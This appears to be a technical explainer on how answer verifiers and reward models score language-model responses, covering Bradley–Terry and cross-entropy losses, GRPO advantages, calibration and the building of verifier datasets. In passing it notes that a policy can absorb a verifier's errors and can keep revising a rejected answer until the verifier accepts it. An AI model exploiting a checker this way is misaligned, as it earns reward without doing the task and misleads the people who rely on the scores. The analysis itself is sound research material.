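# Answer verification and reward modelling in large language models: two objectives and the training data each needs

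## What a verifier and a reward model each do

A large language model can write many responses of varying quality to the same prompt. Developers who want to train a model towards its better responses, or to pick a good response out of several, need a way to score responses automatically, because people cannot read them all. They mostly use two kinds of scorer. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether a response is correct. A reward model gives each response a number, and its developers train it to give higher numbers to the responses people prefer. People often prefer correct responses, so the two scorers frequently agree. They can also disagree, because whether a response is correct and whether it is better than another are different questions, and a model needs different training data to answer each.

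### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt. The scorer gives each response a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely. Training pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward, whether or not the designer intended it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a verifier's errors therefore become part of the policy's behaviour.

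Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to one prompt, the scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a scorer that rates every response far too high still picks the same one if the order is unchanged. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, which use extra computation on a query.

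In evaluation, researchers report the share of responses that the scorer accepts. They often use the same scorer for training and evaluation. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used one set of verifiers to compute training rewards and to measure accuracy afterwards. The verifiers were exact string matching for one question-answering dataset, the program Math-Verify for maths problems, test cases for code, and a small language model for trivia, science and medical questions. The small model received the question, the reference answer (the answer taken as correct) and the policy's answer, and output YES or NO.

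### Learning from preferences and learning from checks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from a reward model. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses, train a reward model on those preferences, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The method suits prompts that have no single right response, such as a request to explain opportunity cost, where a scorer has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness.

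Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same loop but replaces the reward model with a correctness check. A response gets a reward of 1 if it passes and usually 0 if it fails, though some developers give partial credit to a program that passes some of its tests. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a short script extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. If the prompt asks for a function, the script runs it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open models. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the method was going to be called "ground truth" rewards. That name fits maths, where a problem has one answer to compare with, but it fits code less well because many different programs can pass the same tests.

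The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made RLVR popular. Its developers combined RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO). Because some prompts are harder than others, a raw reward does not show whether a response was good for its prompt. PPO therefore compares the reward with a prediction from a second network, the critic. GRPO omits the critic, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Instead, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every response earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group.

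### Inputs and outputs

In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026), both scorers take a prompt *x* and a response *y*. The reward model returns a real number, RM(*x*, *y*), and the verifier returns Ver(*x*, *y*), which is either 0 or 1. A 1 from the verifier means the same thing on every prompt, but a reward of 2.3 does not, because the usual training loss, Bradley–Terry, depends only on the difference between two responses' scores.

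The same researchers study how to use the two scorers together. Verification can take a lot of resources, for instance when it means running a long suite of hidden tests. Their algorithm generates a batch of responses, ranks them with a reward model that takes few resources to run, and sends them to the verifier from the top down until one passes. They prove that its expected use of resources is at most 154 times that of an ideal search, which would know in advance how the scores are distributed and how likely each score is to pass. The proof assumes that a response with a higher reward score is at least as likely to pass, but the scores can be on any scale. Dughmi and colleagues found support for this assumption on maths and coding benchmarks, where "better" mostly means "correct".

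A verifier does not have to be a trained model. Gupta and Joshi distinguish three kinds of verifier. Answer checkers extract the final answer, put it in a standard form and test whether it equals the reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example by running unit tests on a program or checking a formal proof in Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response against a reference. All three make errors, either rejecting a correct response (a false negative) or accepting a wrong one (a false positive). For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". A reward model's errors are harder to identify because the people whose preferences it predicts do not always agree.

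### Where the two came from

Trained verifiers for maths go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, and trained a language model to judge solutions to them. For each training problem, the researchers sampled 100 solutions from another model and labelled each by its final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning still counted as correct. The verifier took a problem and a solution, with no reference answer, and output the probability that the solution was correct. Choosing the solution with the highest verifier score out of 100 helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In tests with a smaller model, accuracy began to fall beyond 400 candidates, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong solutions that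 the verifier scores highly.

A reward model, unlike a verifier, is trained to predict which responses people prefer. Researchers had already used human comparisons to train simulated robots, Atari players and summarisers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a wide range of instructions and produced InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model learned to give each response a score that fitted those rankings. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%, so a correctness check would have covered little of the work. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. People preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained against this reward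 model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Three separate choices

Suppose a prompt asks for the chance that two fair dice show a total of 7. The reference answer is 1/6, and a policy writes four responses:

- A gives full working and the answer 1/6.
- B consists only of "6/36".
- C gives polished working and the answer 1/12.
- D consists only of "1/4".

The mistake in C is easy to make. The working includes only three ways to make 7 (1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4) among the 36 outcomes, but each pair can occur in either order.

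A verifier accepts A and B, since 6/36 equals 1/6, and rejects C and D. A rater who values explanation might rank the four A, C, B, D. Both judgments are sound, but neither determines the other. Any cut-off in the rater's ranking that includes B also includes C, which the verifier rejects. The verifier gives A and B the same mark, so its output doesn't show which explains more.

If a best-of-N system had only B, C and D, a verifier would select B, and a reward model that matched this rater's preferences would select C. In GRPO, the verifier's rewards would make A and B more likely. If a reward model gave the responses 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in the rater's order, the average would be 2.5, so training would make the wrong answer C more likely and the correct answer B less likely. Such a reward model would also violate the assumption of Dughmi and colleagues on this prompt, since C scores higher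 than B and has no chance of passing.

The choice between asking for the correct response and asking for the better one is separate from two other choices a developer makes. One is whether to give the scorer a reference answer. A scorer that is given 1/6 only has to compare final answers, so the polish of C makes no difference. Without the reference, it has to solve the problem or find the counting error, and good presentation can mislead it. Cobbe and colleagues used reference answers to label their training data, but their verifier had none when it judged new solutions. References can also help with preference questions. In one evaluation in *Tulu 3*, a language model judged responses against those of a fixed baseline model. The researchers added a human-written response to the judge's prompt for seven kinds of task, but left it out for brainstorming and summarisation, where it did not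 help.

The other choice is the form of the output. Many scorers give only a number, which developers compute from the model's final internal state. A thinking judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict or score. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, reproduces an early prompt of this type from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt instructs a language model to compare two responses, briefly explain the comparison, and then choose one or declare a tie.

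| System | Question | Reference answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based maths checker, such as Math-Verify | Correct? | Yes | Bare yes or no |
| Language-model judge in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* | Correct? | Yes | Bare yes or no |
| Maths verifier of Cobbe and colleagues | Correct? | No | Bare probability |
| Preference reward model of Ouyang and colleagues | Better? | No | Bare score |
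| Thinking judge with the MT-Bench prompt | Better? | No | Explanation, then a verdict |

Other combinations are possible, such as giving a thinking judge the reference answer and asking only whether a response is correct. Scorers also differ in how many responses they take at once. The MT-Bench judge is pairwise, meaning it takes two responses side by side. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues is pointwise, meaning it scores one response at a time, even though it was trained on comparisons.

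A scorer's output format is a poor guide to whether it assesses correctness or quality. One of the scorers in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, outputs YES or NO as a verifier would, but it assesses whether a response is "good" in relevance and factuality. *RMGAP* then converts the model's probability of writing YES into a continuous score. The maths verifier of Cobbe and colleagues also produces a continuous score, but it assesses correctness.

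### Unsettled names

Researchers do not use the two terms consistently. Some apply "verifier" to any learned scorer. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the "weak verifiers" include both reward models trained on human preferences and language models that give a yes-or-no verdict on correctness. The "verifier" in *C2* (2026) is a reasoning model that decides which of two answers is better. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) lists "Reward model/verifier" as a single entry in its table of terms. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a reward model counts as a verifier for a task if it scores correct responses clearly above incorrect ones. A reward model with the dice rater's preferences would not meet this definition.

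The reverse confusion also occurs, with verifiers being called reward models. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues as outcome-supervised reward models, and the Kimi k1.5 developers call their correctness checker a reward model. Lambert traces the term "outcome reward model" to a 2022 paper and finds that some researchers now use it for any verifier trained to predict whether a response is correct.

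Lambert also describes a hybrid approach. Some researchers use correctness labels to pair each correct response with an incorrect one to the same problem, then train on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. In the dice example, the pairs would be A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. Lambert classes the result as an ordinary preference-style reward model because the loss still compares two responses, even though every label in the training data came from checking an answer.

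## What each training loss can and cannot learn

Lambert's hybrid, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to correctness labels, shows that a developer chooses the labels and the loss separately. A loss measures how badly a model fits its training data, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. If two models have the same loss on every possible example, training cannot favour one over the other, however much data it uses. For this reason, the Bradley–Terry loss cannot determine the score at which a response becomes acceptable. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, can determine that threshold.

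### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model originally rated players from the results of their games. In reward modelling, responses take the place of players. The probability that a rater prefers response *y*⁺ to response *y*⁻ on prompt *x* depends on the gap between their scores:

P(*y*⁺ preferred to *y*⁻) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The loss on a preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice:

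Bradley–Terry loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other response, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 points lower.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives this formula from one set of assumptions about raters. Each response has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. If the difference followed a normal distribution instead, the assumptions would give the older Thurstone model.

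Now add a constant *c*(*x*) to the score of every response to prompt *x*. The constant appears in both terms and cancels:

[*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *y*⁻) + *c*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)

Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the preference loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. More preference pairs would not determine the constant, because it cancels in every pair that shares a prompt. This is an old problem in statistics. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt.

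In practice, similar prompts tend to get similar constants because a single network scores them all, but the loss does not depend on what those constants are. This is a problem when developers combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, because each model may have different constants. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) therefore adds a small penalty on the square of *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) + *r*(*x*, *y*⁻), which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. The penalty makes scores from different models comparable, but zero still does not separate correct responses from incorrect ones, because the penalty pushes one response below zero even when both are correct.

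### Cross-entropy on correctness labels

A verifier can learn from single responses. Each has a correctness label *z*, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not, and the model outputs a probability *p* that the label is 1. The loss is

Cross-entropy loss = −*z* log *p* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*)

If a model cannot tell the responses in a set apart, it has to give them all the same output *p*. When a share *q* of them are correct, the average binary cross-entropy loss on the set is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below *q*, zero when *p* equals *q*, and positive when *p* is above *q*. The loss is therefore lowest when *p* = *q*, the probability that a response is correct given what the model can detect.

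An answer is either right or wrong, so an output such as 0.7 describes the model's uncertainty. A verifier with a reference answer can usually distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so its ideal outputs are close to 0 or 1. Without a reference, the ideal outputs are often in between.

Most networks compute a score *s* and then set *p* = σ(*s*). The best score is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and adding any nonzero constant to it raises the average loss. If *q* is 0.5, the best score is 0 and the average loss is 0.69. Adding 1 to the score moves *p* to 0.73 and raises the loss to 0.81.

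Because *p* means the same thing on every prompt, one threshold works for all prompts, and it need not be 0.5. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, and *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) notes that such losses suit any balance of harm between the two kinds of error, given the right threshold. If accepting a wrong response does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the developer should accept only responses with *p* above 0.9.

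The results above describe the ideal solution, which requires enough data, a flexible enough model, and training responses that resemble those the verifier will score. The ideal output also depends on the mix of labels. Suppose 10% of a policy's responses are correct, and a developer rebalances the training set so that half are. Rebalancing multiplies the odds of correctness by nine, so the ideal output for a response with a true 10% chance of being correct becomes 50%.

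*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many labelled solutions are enough to learn a verifier of step-by-step reasoning. It assumes that the learner chooses from a finite set of *H* candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and that each faulty solution has its first mistake labelled. Then (1/ε)(log *H* + log(1/δ)) solutions are enough to find a verifier with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, that is 369 solutions.

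The guarantee covers new solutions from the same source as the training set. It does not cover a model that revises a rejected solution until the verifier accepts it, because the model gets many attempts and later ones may be unlike anything in the training data. Balcan and colleagues also studied a stricter goal, a verifier that rejects all faulty reasoning on most problems while still accepting most correct solutions. If the learner sees only randomly chosen correct solutions, the number of solutions it needs can grow in proportion to *H* rather than its logarithm.

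### The same scores under both losses

The rater ranked the four responses to the dice question A, C, B, D, but only A and B are correct. A reward model that scores the four responses 2, 1, 0 and −1, in that order, reproduces the ranking.

| Response | Correct? | Score | σ(score) | Score + 5 | σ(score + 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.999 |
| C | No | 1 | 0.73 | 6 | 0.998 |
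| B | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.993 |
| D | No | −1 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.982 |

As before, any threshold that accepts B also accepts C. Adding 5 to every score raises σ(score) for C from 0.73 to 0.998, although C is wrong, and leaves the average Bradley–Terry loss over the six possible pairs at 0.21. Training with this loss therefore doesn't make σ(score) a reliable probability that a response is correct. Cross-entropy on the correctness labels rises from 0.61 to 2.51, so training with it would push the scores back down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) accordingly recommends an extra calibration step before using reward scores as probabilities, for example to decide which queries to send to another model.

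The rater in this example cared about more than correctness, but the threshold problem remains even when preferences match correctness perfectly. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to each of two maths problems:

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Problem 2 | −1 | −3 |

Both rankings are right, and each pair has a loss of 0.13. But a threshold low enough to accept the correct response to problem 2 also accepts the wrong response to problem 1. Adding 3 to both scores on problem 2 would fix this, since a threshold of 1 would then work for both problems. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same with or without this change, so minimising the loss does not favour it.

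This scorer still counts as a verifier under the definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, which requires correct responses to score at least δ higher than incorrect responses to the same prompt. Here the margin is 2. The definition compares responses only within a prompt, so a scorer can satisfy it and still be unable to tell whether a single response is correct.

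Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related weakness in *Discretizing Reward Models*: a reward model can give very different scores to equally good responses. They used reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One popular model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

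Their theory explains how this can happen even to a model that ranks responses perfectly. They treat the score as the response's true quality, which comes in whole-number levels, times a prompt-specific multiplier, plus a prompt-specific offset and some noise. If the noise is always less than half the gap between levels, a better response always outscores a worse one, yet two equally good responses almost never tie. A cut-off midway between two levels would remove these false differences without mixing up the levels. But the right cut-off depends on the prompt's multiplier and offset, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the offset.

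### When the missing threshold matters

The prompt constants are harmless for some purposes, such as best-of-N selection, where they cannot change which response wins. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A prompt constant adds the same amount to every policy's average reward, so it does not change which policy is best. *Direct Preference Optimization* concludes that reward functions that differ only by prompt constants have the same optimal policy.

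GRPO removes the constants directly. Gupta and Joshi give its usual formula for the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training promotes or discourages response *i*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

Adding 5 to every reward in the group also adds 5 to the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation stay the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number makes almost no difference either, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards matters there.

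The constants matter whenever someone compares a score with a fixed number. A developer who filters training data by keeping responses that score above 0.5 would discard the correct response to problem 2. A researcher who grades a policy by the share of its responses above a threshold would get a result that depends partly on the arbitrary constants. The same problem affects a system that declines to respond when none of its candidates scores high enough.

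Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, proposed changing the labels to deal with abstention. Their labellers can choose the best response or reject them all. The rejection option has a score of 0, and the model learns

*R*(*x*, *y*) = log P(labeller chooses *y*) − log P(labeller rejects all)

A positive score means that labellers would rather accept the response than reject everything. Because each response is now compared with a fixed option, adding a constant to the responses' scores changes the loss. The derivation assumes that the random parts of a labeller's judgments are independent across options, which Rho and Lee call a tolerable approximation. They warn against rebalancing the data to equalise how often labellers reject everything, since that would shift the zero point.

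Their zero marks the boundary of what labellers find acceptable, and labellers can be more tolerant on some prompts than others. A labeller who missed the counting error in C would accept the response. The rejection option therefore supplies the missing threshold, but it separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, which is not always the same as separating correct from incorrect.

Comparing responses to different prompts is another way to fix the prompts' offsets relative to one another. If a label says that the correct response to problem 2 beats the wrong response to problem 1, the current scores of −1 and 0 give a loss of 1.31, and raising the scores on problem 2 reduces it. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant, shared by all of them, remains free. Sun and colleagues found that cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models for best-of-N selection,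 especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. The labels in their experiments came from another reward model, which can compare any two responses by their scores. People may struggle to supply such labels when the responses are as different as a proof and a poem.

### Groups with no correct response

The two kinds of reward can still train the policy differently under GRPO, even though it cancels the constants. If all four responses in a group are wrong, a verifier gives each a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy does not change. A reward model might give the same responses 1, 0, 0 and −1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first response more likely even though it is wrong.

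*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed this effect for graded rewards in which a negative number means a wrong response. A wrong response gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group's mean, which happens often on hard problems and early in training. The paper proposes subtracting either the group's mean or the lowest reward that a correct response can get, whichever is higher. If that lowest reward were 2 in the example above, the advantages before any division would be −1, −2, −2 and −3, and training would discourage all four responses. This method works only if the lowest reward for a correct response is known, as it is in a grading scheme with a pass mark. Bradley–Terry scores have no such threshold.

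Promoting the best of several wrong responses can sometimes help. If the best one used the right method but made an arithmetic error in the last line, making it more likely could bring the policy closer to a correct solution. A yes-or-no reward cannot give such partial credit or rank responses that are all correct, but a preference score can. Whether promoting a wrong response helps depends on whether its higher score reflects progress towards the right answer or only better presentation.

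Groups whose responses are all right or all wrong can be very common. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, all *G* responses in a group get the same binary reward with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With *p* = 0.25 and four responses, that is 32%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 69% across 800 groups of four, logged while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. After rounding, 55% of the groups were all wrong and 15% were all right. The share was so high because the model solved some problems almost every time and others almost never.

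The lost signal comes from subtracting the group's mean, not from the binary labels. Nie and colleagues replaced the advantage with 2*r* − 1, which is +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the other responses in the group. When every response in a group is wrong, training then makes them all less likely and shifts probability to others, some of which may be correct. After 200 training steps with groups of four, average accuracy on the test problems was 73.8%, against 28.4% with a version of GRPO that subtracted the mean. With groups of eight, which are less often all correct or all wrong, the figures were 85.8% and 81.7%. Correctness labels can be used with these fixed advantages because 0 and 1 mean the same thing on every prompt.

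### Where the two objectives overlap

For many uses, a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency and argue that the Bradley–Terry loss is just one way to achieve it. They assume that each response has a true value and that raters choose correctly more often as the gap between two values grows. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the raters' choices will also mostly agree with the true order.

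Sun and colleagues propose an alternative to Bradley–Terry that resembles verifier training. It splits every preference pair, labels the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0, and trains an ordinary classifier on the separate responses. The classifier's score before the sigmoid serves as the reward. They compared this method with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of conversations, and judged each reward model by how well it selected from 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better and were less sensitive to wrong labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

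The ideal output of such a classifier is the probability that a response beats a randomly chosen rival, so the classifier is not necessarily a verifier, despite its loss. If the rater compares every pair of dice responses, A wins all three of its comparisons, C wins two, B wins one and D wins none, so their ideal outputs are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 then accepts C, which is wrong, and rejects B, which is correct.

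The result is different if every pair contains one correct and one incorrect response, with the correct one always chosen. "Chosen" then means "correct", and the classifier learns to output 1 for the correct response and 0 for the wrong one on both maths problems. A threshold of 0.5 works for both, although the pairs are the same ones that gave Bradley–Terry no common threshold. Both the labels and the loss affect what a scorer can learn:

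| Labels | Bradley–Terry loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or not | How strongly raters prefer one response to another on the same prompt | Probability of winning a comparison |
| Correct or not | Correct responses above wrong ones on each prompt, with no common threshold | Probability of being correct |

Bradley–Terry training can still teach a model to recognise correct responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* examines this for implicit reward models, which score a response by how much more likely the trained language model, π, is to write it than the starting model, π_ref, was. The score is β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)), where β is a fixed positive number. Such a model may be able to learn to verify solutions without also learning to write them, even though raising a response's score means raising its probability.

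The paper proves that an implicit reward model can be a verifier with margin δ even if its total probability of writing a correct response is at most e^(δ/β) times that of the starting model. For example, multiplying the starting probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, makes every correct response score exactly δ more than every wrong one. With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4, so a model that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct solution would still have less than a one-in-a-hundred-million chance.

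The theorem shows that such a verifier exists, but not that training will find it. An experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is thought to be hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of one valid cycle and one invalid route ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but generated no valid cycles. The test compared two responses to the same prompt, so it did not check whether one threshold would work for every network.

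A developer can also train one network with both kinds of objective. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached two outputs to a shared language model. They trained one on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and the other to predict absolute ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They prove that, when both outputs are optimally trained, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average rating. The proof assumes bounded internal features, enough variation in the data, and preferences that do not conflict with the average rating. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a response can still rate low on correctness if its other ratings are high.

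### Turning a score into a probability of correctness

Someone who already has a reward model can ask how often responses with a given score turn out to be correct. Dughmi and colleagues write this as

*h*ₓ(*r*) = P(response passes the verifier | its reward score is *r*)

The subscript *x* shows that the function belongs to one prompt. If *h*ₓ is known, it turns a score into a verdict: accept the response if *h*ₓ(*r*) is high enough. It can also guide decisions about when to pay for verification. Dughmi and colleagues prove that the ideal search sends a response to the verifier if *h*ₓ(*r*) exceeds a break-even value τ, which solves

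(cost of verifying) × (average of max(*h*ₓ(*r*) − τ, 0)) = τ × (cost of generating and scoring)

For example, suppose that generating and scoring a response takes 1 unit of compute and verifying it takes 10. Half of the responses have scores that imply an 80% chance of passing, and the other half have scores that imply 10%. Then τ is 0.67, so the ideal search verifies only the high-scoring half. It uses 15 units on average to find a response that passes.

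In practice, estimating *h*ₓ requires responses that have both a score and a correctness label. *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2013) shows that a good model of the probability of correctness already gives a good ranking, and that a threshold of 0.5 turns it into a good classifier. A good ranking can also be converted into a good classifier or good probabilities, but the conversion depends on the data and therefore needs labels.

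Isotonic regression is a common way to convert scores to probabilities. It finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) proves that this recovers the true probabilities if the ranking of all examples together is the best possible one. However, Bradley–Terry training on same-prompt pairs orders only the responses within each prompt.

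In the two maths problems, the ranking within each problem is perfect, but pooling all four responses puts the correct response to problem 2 (−1) below the wrong response to problem 1 (0). Isotonic regression cannot give the lower score a higher probability, so it gives both 0.5. Fitting a separate curve for each problem would solve this, but it would require correctness labels for responses to every new problem, and anyone who can supply those already has a verifier. Dughmi and colleagues warn that a single conversion fitted to past data may not transfer, because the relation between scores and correctness can vary across prompts and subjects.

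Separate curves would not help with the dice question, where the wrong response C scores higher than the correct response B. An isotonic regression curve cannot fall as the score rises, so it would give both responses a probability of 0.5.

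## How training data for verifiers is built

To learn to separate correct responses from incorrect ones, a model needs training data that labels each response as correct or incorrect. Developers of verifiers have collected hundreds of thousands of responses to find useful examples. They have also had to make many small decisions about what counts as correct, even for maths answers, where a program can compare two numbers.

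### What one example contains

A typical training example has a question, a reference answer, a response and a correctness label. For the dice question, an example could contain the question, the reference 1/6, the response "6/36" and the label "correct". The label applies to that response alone, so developers can add or drop other responses to the same question without changing the label.

Some developers give the verifier the reference answer. Others, including Cobbe and colleagues, use it only to produce the label. Shi and Jin (2025) did the same in *Heimdall*, with a verifier for competition maths. A rule-based program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference, and the verifier, also called Heimdall, received only the problem and the solution.

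Software tests can take the place of a reference answer. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer for coding agents, which are language models that edit software over many steps. They labelled an attempted bug fix a success if the code then passed tests it had previously failed. They call the scorer a reward model, but like a verifier, it outputs YES or NO for whether the attempt solved the task.

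### From 1.3 million responses to a training set

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, describe each stage of building a large dataset for verifiers that see the reference answer. They collected about 1.3 million responses from 53 models to benchmark questions in maths, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Most of the responses were easy to judge, so the researchers filtered them in stages:

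1. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, judged each response without writing out any reasoning. On several maths benchmarks, the program Math-Verify judged it too. If all the judges agreed, the researchers discarded the response.
2. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each remaining response several times, using different prompts and writing out its reasoning. If its verdicts agreed, the response went into the training set. This stage supplied 54,420 examples.
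3. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that a reference answer cannot settle, such as proofs. People then labelled the roughly 5,000 responses that were still in dispute.
4. Most of the disputed responses turned out to be wrong. The researchers dropped some that closely resembled one another, which left 2,817 responses for a test set called VerifierBench.

Models can agree and still be wrong. If all three Qwen models make the same mistake about a response, the first stage discards that response as easy, although a verifier could learn a lot from it. The second stage can also put DeepSeek-V3's consistent mistakes into the training labels.

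Annotators could also label a response "invalid", which applies to about 7% of VerifierBench. Most of the catalogued cases are responses that break off partway, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. Liu and colleagues separate these from wrong answers because a response cut off by a length limit, for example, is little evidence of whether the model could solve the problem.

The researchers then generated two more sets of examples. One, with 18,118 examples, teaches the verifier to recognise equivalent formulas. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each reference answer in one to three other forms, for instance by turning a fraction into a decimal or rearranging an expression. A computer algebra program checked that the new forms were equivalent, and experts reviewed a sample.

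The other set, of 24,294 examples, targets known mistakes. Experts went through 5,000 labelled responses and noted why automatic judges had misjudged them. The researchers grouped these reasons, turned them into 34 templates, and had DeepSeek-V3 generate examples from each. Many of the templates concern what the question asks for. An equivalent but unsimplified answer is wrong only if the question asks for a simplified expression, so "6/36" is a correct answer to the dice question but would be incorrect if the question had asked for a fraction in lowest terms. Other templates concern responses that change their answer partway through, where only the last answer counts.

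### How well the resulting verifiers perform

Liu and colleagues trained verifiers of three sizes on the combined 96,832 examples and tested them on VerifierBench, counting "invalid" as incorrect. The table shows the results averaged over four subject areas. F1 is high only if a verifier accepts most correct responses and few incorrect ones.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.9% | 42.1% |
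| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 87.7% |

The Qwen model and DeepSeek-V3 score low partly because the test set contains only responses on which the small Qwen models disagreed with each other or with Math-Verify, and on which DeepSeek-V3 then gave inconsistent verdicts. GPT-4.1 was not used in the filtering, so it makes a fairer comparison. All the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have lowered the scores of the general-purpose ones.

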